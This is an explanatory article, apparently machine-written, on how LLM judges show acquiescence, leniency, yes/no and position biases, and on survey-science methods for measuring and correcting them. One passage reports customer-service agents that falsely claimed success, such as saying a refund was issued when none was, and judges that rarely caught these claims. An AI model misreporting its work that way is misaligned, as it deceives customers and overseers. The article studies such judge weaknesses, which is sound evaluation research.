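# Response-style biases in language model judges and survey-science methods for correcting them

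## How language model judges give verdicts, and what survey researchers mean by a response style

An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate work such as an essay, a translation, a computer program or another AI system's output. The practice developed because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by the words it shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes writing coherent or original. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a general arrangement in which the judge receives the work, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, often with an explanation and advice on improving the work.

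Developers use the results to rank models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several drafts and to decide which examples go into training data. In some training methods the judge's score is itself the reward that another model learns to raise. Companies also run judges over the actions of AI agents to flag misbehaviour. The verdict usually takes one of three forms, each with its own kind of prompt:

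- A yes/no verdict: "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Sydney. Is the answer correct? Reply yes or no."
- A score on a scale: "Rate the accuracy of this summary from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)."
- A choice between candidates: "Here are two replies to a customer, A and B. Which is more helpful? Reply A or B."

Researchers call an evaluation pointwise when the judge assesses one item at a time, with either a yes/no verdict or a score, and pairwise when it compares two candidates. A pair of scores implies a preference, but the two formats can give different results for the same answers. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 and still fail to prefer A consistently when the two appear side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also conflict with each other, since a judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Psychologists described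 a similar discrepancy between question formats in human test-takers eighty years ago.

### From response sets to response styles

In *Response Sets and Test Validity* (1946), the psychologist Lee Cronbach defined a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer a test item differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* explains that a test meant to measure one characteristic may therefore also measure a second, which would not have affected the score if the questions had been in a different format.

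Cronbach had already studied a simple case in 1942, the true-false examination, where students who do not know an answer tend to mark "true". Suppose one student knows 90 percent of the answers and another knows 60 percent, and both mark "true" whenever they do not know. Both score 100 percent on the true statements, so those statements do not distinguish the two students. On the false statements they score 90 and 60 percent, a 30-point gap that is twice what coin-flip guessing would leave. A judge that answers yes whenever it is in doubt likewise passes all the good work, so its errors appear only on bad work.

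Cronbach's definition covers both a mood that lasts for one sitting and a habit that lasts for years. In 1958, Douglas Jackson and Messick proposed calling the lasting kind a "response style". In the research memorandum *Response Sets*, Messick (1964) defines a style as a consistency in how someone responds to the form of a test, apart from its specific content. This consistency endures over time and appears in other tests and even outside testing.

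Messick's catalogue runs to a dozen kinds, including a taste for guessing, a preference for speed over accuracy and a tendency to fake. Survey researchers have since narrowed the list to habits in the use of the answer categories. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define eight, of which four get most of the attention:

| Style | What the respondent does, whatever the content | Effect on the data |
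|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agrees, using the top categories | Raises the average |
| Disacquiescence | Disagrees, using the bottom categories | Lowers the average |
| Midpoint responding | Picks the middle category | Pulls the average to the middle and shrinks the spread |
| Extreme responding | Picks the highest and lowest categories | Widens the spread |

Most researchers now exclude careless answering and socially desirable answering from the list of response styles. Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, in *Response biases*, exclude the first because it involves no preference for particular categories, and the second because respondents have to understand a question to make themselves look good. Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, add that both habits vary with the stakes and the mental effort involved, whereas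 midpoint and extreme responding are tied to the rating scale itself. Messick had counted desirability as a response set, so the boundary is partly a matter of convention. It is still useful for LLM judges because it separates response styles from reactions to the work being judged, such as a preference for long or confident answers, which may be a serious bias.

Different causes can also produce the same pattern of answers. Someone who keeps choosing the middle category may be evasive, undecided or bored, or may read the labels differently from other people. Messick's example is a questionnaire with the options "like", "indifferent" and "dislike". If one person marks "like" for anything he does not dislike and another only for things he actively wants, they get quite different scores even when their interests are identical.

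### Style, opinion and noise in one equation

In the simplest theory of measurement, an answer depends only on the true value and random error. Brown (2016), in *Response distortions in self-reported and other-reported measures*, adds systematic distortion as a third influence, and warns that an analyst who leaves it out of the model will mistake it for part of the true value. Asking more questions reduces the random error in the average answer but doesn't reduce the effect of a response style. If the random error in one answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average of 25 answers has a standard deviation of 0.2. A style that adds half a point to every answer still adds half a point to the average.

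A response style can also make unrelated attitudes appear correlated. If two unrelated attitudes each have a variance of 1 across people, and a shared tendency to agree adds a variance of 0.4 to both scores, the scores will correlate at 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29, ignoring random error. Real surveys contain such correlations. *Response styles in marketing research* (Baumgartner and Steenkamp, 2001) analysed consumer surveys from 11 countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that health consciousness and ethnocentrism correlated at 0.28 in the raw scores from that study, and at 0.02 after controlling for response styles.

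Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put the three influences into one equation, which they apply to people and to language models alike:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to question j, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure is θᵢ (theta), expressed on the same scale. The keying kⱼ is +1 if agreeing with the statement indicates more of the trait and −1 if it indicates less. The style bᵢ is positive if the respondent tends to agree and negative if they tend to disagree. Keying does not apply to bᵢ, because style shifts the answer in the same direction whatever the statement means. The term εᵢⱼ is noise.

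The statement "I worry about things" measures neuroticism and has a keying of +1. Anna is fairly anxious (θ = 4) and has no response style (b = 0), so ignoring noise, she answers 3 + (4 − 3) + 0 = 4. Ben has an average temperament (θ = 3) but agrees with most things (b = 1), so he answers 3 + (3 − 3) + 1 = 4. For any statement with a keying of +1, the midpoint cancels and the expected answer is θ + b. We can only learn the sum of the two unknowns from these answers, so we can't distinguish Anna and Ben from each other or from anyone else whose trait and style add up to 4.

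A hundred more statements of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of the sum θ + b but leave θ and b as uncertain as before. The measurement would still look good, because a shared style makes answers rise and fall together across respondents, which raises standard reliability figures such as Cronbach's alpha. Separating Anna from Ben takes a statement that points the other way, such as "I keep my cool", with a keying of −1. The expected answer is now 2m − θ + b. Anna gives a 2 and Ben gives another 4. Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels b, and half the difference estimates the trait's distance from the midpoint.

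The same logic applies to all three judge formats. For a yes/no verdict, "Is the answer correct?" and "Does the answer contain an error?" have opposite keyings. For a choice between candidates, the keying depends on the position of the better candidate. Meyer and colleagues make this point with gambling tasks, in which the risky option must sometimes be A and sometimes B, because if it were always B, a preference for risk would look the same as a preference for the letter B.

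The equation describes only styles that push answers in one direction. It can't represent extreme responding, which moves answers away from the midpoint, or midpoint responding, which moves them toward it, because adding a single constant shifts every answer the same way. It also ignores the ends of the scale. For a respondent with θ = 5 and b = 1, the equation gives an answer of 6, but a five-point scale stops at 5, so part of the style's effect goes unrecorded.

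### Respondents and raters

Anna and Ben were describing themselves, so the trait being measured and the response style belonged to the same person. A rater scores someone or something else, such as an essay, a job applicant or a patient. An LLM judge is a rater, so the quality it reports belongs to the work. Many judges can score the same work, and one judge can score many works. A psychologist measuring Ben's anxiety through his own answers can't compare them with other people's in this way, because only Ben can report his own experience.

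Industrial psychologists were writing about problems with raters a generation before Cronbach's paper. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the history of their terms. In 1920, Edward Thorndike described halo, the tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior and to rate every separate quality accordingly. Raters who score high have been called "lenient" since 1929, and those who score low "severe" since 1931. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) adds central tendency, the clustering of scores around the middle of the scale. According to Wetzel and colleagues, people who rate others show the same response styles as people who rate themselves, as well as halo and severity. Research on survey response styles and research on rater effects are therefore both relevant to LLM judges, though their terms overlap without quite matching.

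Severity, the opposite of leniency, is the term that most needs care. Eckes's definition requires a comparison, either with other raters of the same work or with benchmark scores that experts have agreed on. Many of the studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed instead called a rater lenient if the rater's average score lay above the midpoint of the scale. That assumes the average performance is middling, but employers try to raise it by selecting and training their staff. Similarly, a judge that passes 90 percent of answers is not lenient if 90 percent are correct. Eckes's two comparisons can give different results. If every judge in a panel scores one point too high, each is lenient compared with the benchmark but not compared with the other judges.

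Leniency is also easy to confuse with acquiescence, since both produce a high score for "The answer is accurate". Adding a leniency term to the response equation shows where they part:

xᵢₙⱼ = m + kⱼ(qₙ + λᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢₙⱼ

Here qₙ, the quality of work n, replaces the trait, and λᵢ (lambda) is the leniency of judge i. Leniency is inside the bracket with quality because a lenient judge thinks the work is better than it is. Suppose two judges rate a middling answer, q = 3, and one is lenient by one point while the other is acquiescent by one point. Both give a 4 to "The answer is accurate", but for "The answer contains errors" the lenient judge gives a 2 and the acquiescent judge a 4. Reversing the statement therefore exposes acquiescence but not leniency, because the effect of leniency reverses along with that of quality. Leniency can be detected only by comparing a judge with other raters,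 as in statistical models that estimate a severity for each judge, or by testing the judge on work of known quality.

Asking a judge to choose between two candidates removes the effect of leniency. If the judge inflates the value of every candidate by the same amount, or multiplies all values by the same positive factor, the better candidate still wins. Brown recommends forced choices to survey designers for this reason. A preference for whichever candidate comes first still affects the verdict, because it favors only one of the two.

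Halo is harder to identify, because high correlations between a judge's scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness may mean either that the judge based all three on one overall impression or that good answers tend to be good in every way. Wetzel and colleagues note that correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations. To separate them, they describe adding some questions with no real connection to the rest and treating any positive correlation with those questions as a measure of halo. The layout of the form may also matter. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 finding that the correlation between ratings of two traits varied with the distance between them on the page, which is a reason for caution about prompts that ask a judge for six scores at once.

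Restriction of range is a broader term than central tendency and means that scores bunch together around any point on the scale. A judge that gives nearly everything 8 out of 10 restricts the range without favouring the middle.

### Four tests of a response style

An LLM judge that says yes too often has a bias. Survey researchers' definitions make that bias a response style only if it meets four further conditions. Messick's definition requires it to be independent of content, hold across tests and endure over time. The fourth condition comes from Meiser and colleagues, who define styles as individual differences in the use of the answer format.

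Independence from content is the hardest property to establish from a judge's ordinary verdicts, because a high rate of yes may reflect good work. Survey researchers address the equivalent problem by adding questions that are unrelated to one another. Hardly anyone's opinions would lead them to agree with 14 unrelated statements, so a person who does is probably showing a response style. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas relay a recommendation to use five such questions for each measure of a style in ordinary surveys, and 10 to 14 in studies of the styles themselves. A judge could be tested in the same way, with unrelated questions about unrelated pieces of work, where yes is the right answer half the time. Some of the questions need to be difficult because, in Messick's account, acquiescence operates mainly when the respondent lacks knowledge or certainty, and a judge tested only on obvious cases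 might look free of it.

A response style is consistent across questions if the same individual leans the same way throughout. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires*, observe that how much damage a style does depends heavily on this consistency, since a lean that comes and goes partly cancels itself. The evidence from human respondents is mixed. One group of researchers measured styles twice, once from a survey's own questions and once from a separate set of unrelated questions. The two measures of extreme responding correlated moderately to strongly, but the two measures of acquiescence barely agreed about which people were acquiescent. Similarly, if a judge leaned towards yes when checking facts and towards no when checking tone, it would be misleading to describe its acquiescence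 as a single trait.

Researchers once seriously disputed whether response styles are stable over time. In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer attacked the whole idea of response styles in *The Great Response-Style Myth*. Later studies that followed the same people found evidence against his view. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave respondents two online questionnaires a year apart with no questions in common, and found an important stable component across the four main styles. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used a German panel study and random sets of questions. Lasting differences between people accounted for an average of 49 to 59 percent of the variation in extreme responding and acquiescence at any one time. That is a large share over eight years, though the remaining half or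 so depended on the occasion.

The idea of time is hard to apply to a language model judge. A model whose parameters do not change may return the same answer to the same prompt next year, but this shows only that the computation is repeatable. Giving the judge a new prompt about new work is more like giving a person a questionnaire with new questions. The closer parallel to a person growing older is perhaps the next version of the model, though it may have been trained quite differently.

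A tendency is a response style, and not a property of the question, when individuals differ in it. Survey researchers trace response styles partly to the respondent and partly to the instrument. For example, people agree more over the telephone than on paper, and in one set of experiments midpoint responding appeared once a scale had nine or more categories. If every judge gave inflated scores on a ten-point scale and accurate ones on a five-point scale, the remedy would be to change the scale. Each judge would need its own correction if some inflated and others deflated scores on the same scale. It is not obvious what counts as an individual judge. Meyer and colleagues treat each of 56 models as one respondent, but the same model with two different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives it, could reasonably count as one judge or two.

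## Yes-bias: leniency, the word "yes" and the affirmative verdict

When a judge accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, it may lack the fact or apply a low standard. It may also answer "yes" to most questions, or give affirmative verdicts unusually often, however they are worded. The term "yes-bias" covers all of these causes, but they need different remedies. A more capable model would help with the missing fact, but perhaps not with a tendency to say "yes", which requires changing the answer format.

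### How much bad work gets through

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how much bad work language model judges let through. Language models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and human experts marked the comments from six of these models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or mention code that the student never wrote. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the comments. Most accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments (the true positive rate), and most rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones (the true negative rate).

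Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid. If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, a judge that passes 96 percent of valid comments and rejects 25 percent of invalid ones will pass 888 of the 925 valid comments and reject about 19 of the 75 invalid ones. About 91 percent of its verdicts will be right, compared with 92.5 percent for a program that passes every comment.

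The damage grows when the same judge moves to worse material. If half of a model's comments are invalid, the judge still passes 85.5 percent of them, and a developer who takes the pass rate at face value will badly overrate the model. (A developer who knows both rates from a sample of human labels can correct for this.)

A common defence is a majority vote among several judges, which removes mistakes that judges make independently. These judges mostly made the same mistake, so the majority of the 14 rejected only 19.2 percent of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore used a "minority veto", under which a comment fails if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the true negative rate to 30.9 percent, with a true positive rate of 95.5 percent. In the batch of 1,000, the veto catches 23 of the 75 invalid comments, compared with 14 for the majority vote.

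The veto is much better at estimating how good a model is overall than at finding its bad comments. In the same batch, it wrongly passes 52 comments and wrongly rejects 42. These errors nearly cancel, so it passes 935 comments when 925 are valid. Its estimates of the share of valid comments were therefore off by at most 2.8 percentage points across the six models. Majority voting was off by up to 4.8 points, and by up to 14.8 before the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts.

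The four-vote threshold has no special significance. The researchers needed human labels to find it, because a threshold that is too low rejects good work along with bad. All 14 judges agreed in passing only about 58 percent of the valid comments, so a one-vote veto could reject up to 42 percent of them. It would also miss the 26 percent of invalid comments that no judge caught. Shared blind spots limit other panels too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 items on which one automatic judge, the Decider, was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three LLM judges repeated the wrong answer on 73 of them.

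### The words "yes" and "no"

Jain and colleagues call their finding an "agreeableness bias", though they define it only as the gap between the two rates. Detecting acquiescence takes reversed questions, which Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put to five models, among them GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The material was nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five wordings:

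- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the options "valid" and "void".
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

An acquiescent respondent should say "yes" when asked whether a clause is valid more often than it chooses "valid" over "void". In English, all five models did the opposite, answering "no" between 31 and 203 percent more often than they had chosen the equivalent of "void". Both agreement wordings also increased the number of "no" answers. In the disagreement wording, "no" means that the clause is valid, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral wording. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which did so 83 percent less often. Braun concludes that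 the models lean towards "no" in English, whichever side it supports. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

The conclusion about the disagreement wording depends on an odd comparison of answers that mean "valid" with answers that mean "void". Comparing the agreement and disagreement wordings with each other avoids the problem. A respondent who treats them as opposites says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so "yes" should make up half of all answers to the pair. In Braun's English counts, GPT-4o said "yes" 3,335 times out of 6,788, or 49 percent, while the other four models each said it between 60 and 65 percent of the time. On this measure most of the models lean towards "yes". The surplus of "no" in the earlier comparison may be partly due to the neutral question, which can also bias answers.

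Other models lean strongly toward "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences about words like "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? The right answer is "yes", but replacing "true" with "false" makes it "no". Each model's score was its accuracy on the "yes" items or the "no" items, whichever was lower, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 did better than random guessing. Most had a fixed preference for one word, but the preferred word varied by model. This is evidence that response style differs between models, and against a single yes-bias shared by all of them.

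### Splitting one answer into four parts

In an ordinary yes/no question, the word "yes" is also the affirmative verdict, and it usually comes first in the list of options. Reversing the question can show that something other than the content affects the answer, but not whether it is the word, the verdict or the position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the three independently. The questions concerned 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and harming one person to help others, in which one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. The study ran 1.35 million trials, but its main results cover only 18 of the dilemmas because the other two led some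 models to refuse.

The first step is to reverse the question's polarity. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses breaking the rule when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 80 percent of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 40 percent of the time. Its stance is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which is mild approval. Its pull towards "yes" is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Both quantities run from −1 to +1.

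Huang measured the pull with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Reversing the order changes the sign of a position preference but not of a word preference, so half the sum of the two measurements is the word effect and half the difference is the position effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode off, the pull was −0.91 with "yes" first, and Huang's figures imply −0.49 with "no" first. That gives a word effect of −0.70, towards "no", and a position effect of −0.21, towards the second option. This word effect means the model said "yes" about 15 percent of the time, averaged over both orders, whereas a consistent respondent would have said it half of the time.

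The word effect still mixes two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang separated them by replacing the answer words with the letters A and B. Each letter stands for the affirmative answer in half of the prompts, the affirmative answer comes first in half, and half the prompts ask about approval and the rest about opposition. Crossing these three choices gives eight forms of each question, and across them any preference for a letter, a position or one side of the dilemma cancels out. If affirmative answers still outnumber negative ones, the model has what Huang calls verdict attachment.

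| Model | Pull with "yes" first | Position effect | Word effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning effort | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Luna's verdict attachment was the largest in the study (95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.58) and corresponds to affirmative verdicts in about 71 percent of answers. It was still between +0.16 and +0.42 when Huang used other label pairs and levels of reasoning effort. A test that only reversed the question would nevertheless rank Luna as one of the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. Luna's word effect may be small because a pull towards the word "no" offsets the pull towards the affirmative verdict, although the two figures come from different answer formats. The estimates for Sonnet 4.5 and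 Haiku 4.5 are less certain than they look because some of their data were incomplete.

More reasoning weakened some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's overall pull moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as the requested effort rose. Its pull in the ordinary yes/no format stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so testing only that format would have missed the improvement.

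Messick's observation that acquiescence operates mainly under uncertainty also has a parallel here. Huang estimated each model's stance θ on each dilemma separately, from ratings on numerical scales, and then fitted this equation:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Here m is the size of the pull, and s sets how gradually the answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a model with no stance (θ = 0) endorses the course 73 percent of the time in one wording and 27 percent in the other. With a firm stance (θ = 0.8), it does so 99 and 95 percent of the time. The bias m is the same in both cases, but it would hardly show on a set of easy questions.

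Huang asked moral questions with no agreed answer, and none of the models was grading anything, so Luna's +0.42 doesn't measure how often Luna would pass bad work. In grading, a judge attached to the affirmative verdict would favor a wrong answer when asked "Is this correct?" and penalize it when asked "Does this contain an error?" Huang also removed the answer options, letting the models state their decisions in their own words, and had a second model classify the responses. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3 percent of them, so free text may be a practical way to avoid the problem, at least where the decision is easy to state.

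### Missing the error or agreeing too readily

The student programs, unlike the moral dilemmas, had errors to find, so the true negative rates may be low simply because the judges missed what was wrong with the feedback. Reversing the question can't distinguish this from leniency, because a judge that overlooks an error changes its answer just as a lenient judge does.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, offers a way to separate the two. It treats each verdict as a comparison between the evidence and a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H can stand for the share of good work that a judge passes and F for the share of bad work that it passes:

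d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge distinguishes good work from bad, and is zero if it can't. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means the judge passes work readily. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for good and bad work.

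A judge with the programming study's true positive rate of 96 percent and true negative rate of 25 percent has H = 0.96 and F = 0.75. Its d′ is 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.1, and its c is about −1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate in that study (53.5 percent) and the lowest true positive rate (83.8 percent). Its d′ is also about 1.1, but its c is −0.4, so it was stricter than the other judge and no better at telling good comments from bad.

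Both explanations are partly right. The lenient threshold explains why the errors fall mostly on bad comments, and the low sensitivity explains why there are so many. With a d′ of 1.1 and a neutral threshold, a judge would pass about 71 percent of good comments and reject about 71 percent of bad ones, and few developers would accept that error rate. A lenient threshold also doesn't necessarily indicate a bias toward agreement. If 92.5 percent of comments are good and d′ is 1.1, the most accurate threshold rejects only about 4 percent of the bad ones.

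*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a simpler model, close to Cronbach's account of students who mark "true" when they don't know. It assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊. On trivia answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, while Llama-2 70B had 0.66 and 0.99. Most of the judges passed answers when in doubt. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98 percent of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34 percent of answers that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that left out the numbers after some of the names. It may have detected the omission and still rated the answer good enough.

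Stronger evidence for poor detection comes from a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that falsely claimed success, for example by saying they had issued a refund when the database showed none. Advani combined each judge's verdict and stated confidence into a suspicion score, then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a false claim of success scores higher than a genuine success (0.5 is chance). If a judge were equally reluctant to call any agent a failure, all its suspicion scores would be lower, but the AUROC would stay the same. None of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on the words in the transcripts reached 0.83.

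Even so, a tendency to agree can contribute to poor detection. Advani's judges gave higher completion scores to transcripts in which the agent confidently asserted success, whether or not the task was done. A judge that trusts confident claims is less able to distinguish false ones from true ones, which lowers its AUROC just as ignorance does. But no judge's AUROC exceeded 0.65 even after the agent's closing message was removed, which suggests that such trust was not the whole problem.

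Mistakes in both directions also point to poor detection. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that ordinary LLM judges accepted flawed proofs and also rejected valid ones, sometimes for gaps that did not exist. Agreeableness would not explain the wrong rejections. An agent that checked each step separately found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones. Explaining a flaw also seems to be harder than giving a verdict. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99 percent at the least detailed level of proof checking and 71 percent at the level that also required detailed explanations of the flaws in incorrect proofs.

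In other cases the judge can find the error but passes the work anyway. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that a human grader gave 1 point out of 7. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times with each of two prompt templates. With one template the average grade was 2.94, and a typical response pointed out the missing justification. With the other, the grade was 7 every time, and a typical response called the same step "clear and valid". This is only one proof, but lack of ability can't explain the second set of grades. The template must have changed either the model's threshold or how closely it examined the argument.

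Whether a judge writes its verdict or its critique first can have a milder effect of the same kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Judges had a higher true positive rate and a lower true negative rate when they gave the verdict first than when they wrote the critique first. A more lenient threshold would produce this pattern.

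### True negative rates in newer judges

Some judges in studies from 2026 reject nearly all bad work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The prompt always included a review that exposed any violation. The judges rejected at least 99 percent of the flawed recommendations, and 98 percent of those rejections named the requirement the restaurant had failed.

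However, the same judges rejected 39 percent of the correct recommendations, and 60 percent when these came with a detailed account of the recommender's checks. Sensitivity hardly changed, so the account had raised the judges' threshold for accepting a recommendation. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, wrong rejections rose from 58 to 96 percent when the account also included a claim that the recommender had double-checked a requirement. Wrong rejections were partly due to reviews that did not identify the restaurant they described, and adding that information reduced them considerably.

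*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with those of human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The published table implies a true negative rate of about 97 percent and a true positive rate of 85 percent. The judge was stricter than the human raters and sometimes rejected answers for being too vague, a fault that GPT-4 Turbo mostly let pass in the trivia study.

| Judge and task | Good work passed | Bad work rejected | d′ | c |
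|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at 96 and 25 percent, programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | 96% | 25% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same task | 84% | 54% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, same task | 96% | 31% | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Legal answers (*Beyond Case Law*) | 85% | 97% | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Five judges, restaurant recommendations without an account of the checks (Chen and colleagues) | 61% | 99% | 2.4 | +0.9 |

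The higher sensitivities come from different tasks, so they don't show that newer models would do better on the student programs. A review that complains about an $80 meal is easier to use than a subtle mistake in a comment about code. Access to the correct answer probably also helps. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models the verified answers to 600 very hard questions and asked whether another model's answers were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5 percent. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers took the correct verdict from the judges' own consensus wherever at least 90 percent of the judge designs agreed.

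When those judges erred, they usually passed a wrong answer. Such wrong passes made up 81.3 percent of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4 percent with a long, detailed one. Because these are shares of errors rather than true negative rates, they show which way the judges leaned but not how often they passed wrong answers. The lean varied greatly between models. At least 96.6 percent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong passes under every design. On the questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5's only errors were rejections of correct answers. Gemini may have been a special case because another Gemini model wrote the answers. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a more moderate lean for its three best small judges, with wrong passes making up 60 to 65 percent of errors.

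In other studies, too, the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgments about human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how models apply eligibility rules to benefit and insurance cases. In its baseline tests of March 2026, every error was a wrongful refusal. But in a later set of harder cases, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each declared an ineligible applicant eligible.

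## Position bias and the order of answers

When a judge chooses between two answers, one of them has to come first in the prompt. The judge has position bias if the order affects its choice. (Huang's position effect concerned the order of the words "yes" and "no", not of whole answers.) The usual test runs every pair twice, once in each order, and counts how often the winner changes.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, whichever answer is first in 24, and whichever is last in 6. Its position consistency is 70 percent and its flip rate is 30 percent. Its net preference for the first slot is 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points. A judge with 15 flips in each direction would have the same flip rate and a net preference of zero. Researchers report all of these figures as position bias, so two results that seem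 to conflict may describe different quantities.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families in more than 150,000 evaluations. On answers to MTBench, a set of general questions for chatbots, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On software-development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku fell to 0.23, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown last. Chance explains little of this inconsistency, because when the researchers sent the same prompt three times, the most common verdict made up more than 85 percent of the answers for nearly all the judges.

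The direction of the position preference varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference on MTBench but favoured the last answer on the software tasks, where GPT-4 favoured the first.

Judges changed their verdicts most when the candidates were close in quality. However, Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap by a candidate's win rate, and they counted a changed verdict as half a win for each side. Changed verdicts pull the win rate towards 50 percent, so part of the relationship comes from how the win rate is calculated. If the verdict changes in half of a candidate's comparisons, its win rate must be between 25 and 75 percent, however good or bad the candidate is.

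Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this problem by taking the quality gap from human ratings. They had judges compare school texts that teachers had already rated for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice in 96 percent of the pairs that the teachers had placed furthest apart and in 66 percent of the closest pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied the gap by changing which models wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2 percent of pairs when six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and on 25 percent when a single model wrote all six. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without some description of the pairs.

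### Why the 2026 figures differ

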